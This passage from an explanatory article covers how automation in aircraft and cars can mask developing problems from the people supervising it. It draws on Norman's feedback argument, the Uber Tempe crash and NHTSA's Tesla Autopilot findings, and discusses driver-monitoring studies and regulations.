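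The BEA also criticised the lack of a clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and how the airline and the authorities had learned from earlier incidents. Crews in those incidents had not performed the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, but their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. Crews could therefore survive losing the autopilot and the speed display together, even if they did not follow the procedure.

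### Is automation or missing feedback at fault?

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), published in a Royal Society journal in 1990, Donald Norman argued that designers had failed to give people enough feedback about what the automation was doing. Many people had instead blamed earlier accidents on too much automation.

Norman imagines a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to the first officer. The captain stops steering in both cases, but a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for the cause. Autopilots of the time made the same correction without reporting it. Norman argues that a person can stay informed without steering, as long as the person or system steering keeps them up to date.

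He supports the argument with a 1979 crash that involved no automation, in which a commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod. The first officer had called out the problem, but the captain did not reply. This captain seldom replied anyway, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

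Norman's third case, after Flight 006 and the Cape Cod crash, ended well. In 1987, the flight engineer of a three-engine aircraft noticed that the fuel in one tank was dropping unexpectedly. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight.

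The wheel had been providing feedback all along, both during the fuel leak and on Flight 006, which is a difficulty for Norman's argument. He acknowledges that the information was available but nobody attended to it. When he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the incident report. So the problem was more that the feedback was easy to overlook than that it was missing.

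Adding more signals would not necessarily solve the problem. Norman warned against simple alarms that each go off at a fixed threshold. On Flight 447, for example, another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, which made it harder for the crew to take in anything else they heard. Norman wanted systems that would inform people continually without irritating them, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build them. He thought it would be easy to program an autopilot to report a known problem, such as an unusually large wheel correction, but much harder to make it recognise problems that the designers had not foreseen.

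Norman's argument explains how people detect failures better than how they recover from them. With better feedback, the captain of Flight 006 might have known that he was about to take over an unbalanced aircraft, but the crew of Flight 447 would still have lacked practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

### Advice on autopilots in icing

After the Comair accident, the NTSB concluded that pilots should disengage the autopilot during all operations in icing conditions, so that they can feel how the ice affects the aircraft. After Flight 4184, the FAA had taken a narrower approach. It prohibited autopilot use in aircraft with similar controls and de-icing equipment when pilots saw signs of severe icing, such as ice behind the protected part of the wing. The FAA gave the same reason as the NTSB. To help with recovery, it also told pilots to hold the wheel firmly when disconnecting the autopilot.

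A rule that depends on visible signs does not help a crew that cannot see the ice, as may have been the case on the Comair flight. The NTSB's broader rule avoids this problem but makes pilots fly by hand for much longer, often during a busy approach. The 1968 landing study suggests that they would then miss more instrument failures.

FAA guidance for designers of large aircraft, which van den Eijkel quotes, says that an autopilot can help the crew considerably in unusual conditions and need not always disconnect. It also says that the design should deal with the autopilot's potential to mask a hazard.

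### What accidents leave out

These investigations show that an autopilot can compensate for a developing problem until the crew has little time left, and that a crew can detect a problem immediately and still fail to recover. They cannot show how often either happens, because there is no accident to investigate if a pilot notices a tilted wheel, trims the aircraft and lands normally. The fuel leak is on record only because someone on board reported it voluntarily.

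Investigators also cannot tell from an accident what would have happened if the same crew had been flying by hand. The NTSB judged from the recorded forces that the Comair pilots would probably have noticed the ice. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but the Delft icing experiment showed that hand-flying does not guarantee early detection. Comparing hand-flying with automated flight requires data from many flights of each kind, including uneventful ones. Road traffic produces far more crashes than aviation, but such comparisons are still harder than that number suggests.

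### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly changed its classification, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. When it detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by a second because Uber had designed it to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

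The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. She took hold of the wheel just before the impact and braked after it. She detected the danger too late, which left her almost no time for recovery. She was out of the loop as Merat and colleagues define it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

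It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and seldom checked recordings of what they were doing. It had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving. Other factors were Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

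### Crashes with partial automation

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed a much larger set of 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system, which it closed in April 2024. It set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

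| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| Car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
| Car left the road where grip was low, for example in the wet | 145 |

NHTSA had enough detail on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. That is well above the average takeover time in simulators, so most of these drivers probably either had not seen the hazard or were waiting for the car to deal with it. Crash records show when a driver braked, but not whether the driver had seen the hazard.

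The 111 crashes after an unintentional switch-off resemble the passive autopilot failures in the 1968 landing study. The low-grip crashes are the closest road equivalent to the failures in the Illinois experiments, because the car's response to steering changed while the automation was in use. But NHTSA did not compare these crashes with those of drivers steering by hand on the same wet roads, so we cannot conclude from them that monitoring made drivers slower to notice the loss of grip.

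These counts also cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or another explosive restraint went off, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. A company whose cars send back less data may appear to have fewer crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation, but those reports do not include how far the cars drove with the system on.

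Even knowing the distance driven would not be enough to compare crash rates fairly, because people use partial automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent anyway. Suppose drivers cover 100 million miles with automation, 90 million of them on motorways, and another 100 million by hand, 30 million of them on motorways. Suppose also, as in the table, that automation is slightly more dangerous both on motorways and on other roads.

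| | Motorway crashes per million miles | Other crashes per million miles | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 76 |
| By hand | 0.5 | 2.0 | 155 |

Automation appears to halve the number of crashes even though it raises the crash rate everywhere. A fair comparison must also account for the weather, the car's age, the driver and other safety equipment. In 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analysed crash and insurance records, considering some of these differences. They found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking does.

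### Watching the drivers

Naturalistic studies record people driving in ordinary traffic, usually with in-car cameras, so they include the uneventful journeys that crash records omit. In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 drivers who each used a car with driver assistance for a month. Those whose cars helped with both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. These signs included using a phone and taking both hands off the wheel. Most simulator experiments last an hour or two and would miss this change.

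Also in 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues studied where Tesla drivers on real roads looked before and after they switched off Autopilot. The drivers looked away from the road more, and for longer at a time, while Autopilot was on. The study measured attention, which affects the chance of detecting a failure. It provides little evidence about recovery, because hardly any of these takeovers followed a dangerous failure.

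Driver monitoring systems are meant to keep people attentive by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel or tracking their eyes with a camera. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added controls and alerts. The following April, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

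European Union rules require cars to warn distracted drivers, from July 2024 for new types of car and from July 2026 for all new cars. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance systems, in force since September 2024, requires the systems to check that drivers remain engaged and to issue stronger warnings if they do not.

Such warnings change what drivers do, but that may not be enough to prevent crashes. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received nearly 4,000 reminders to pay attention. They usually responded within a few seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and over time they became quicker to respond before the warnings escalated. But a driver who nudges the wheel in response to a reminder may still fail to notice a stopped vehicle ahead or to steer around it.
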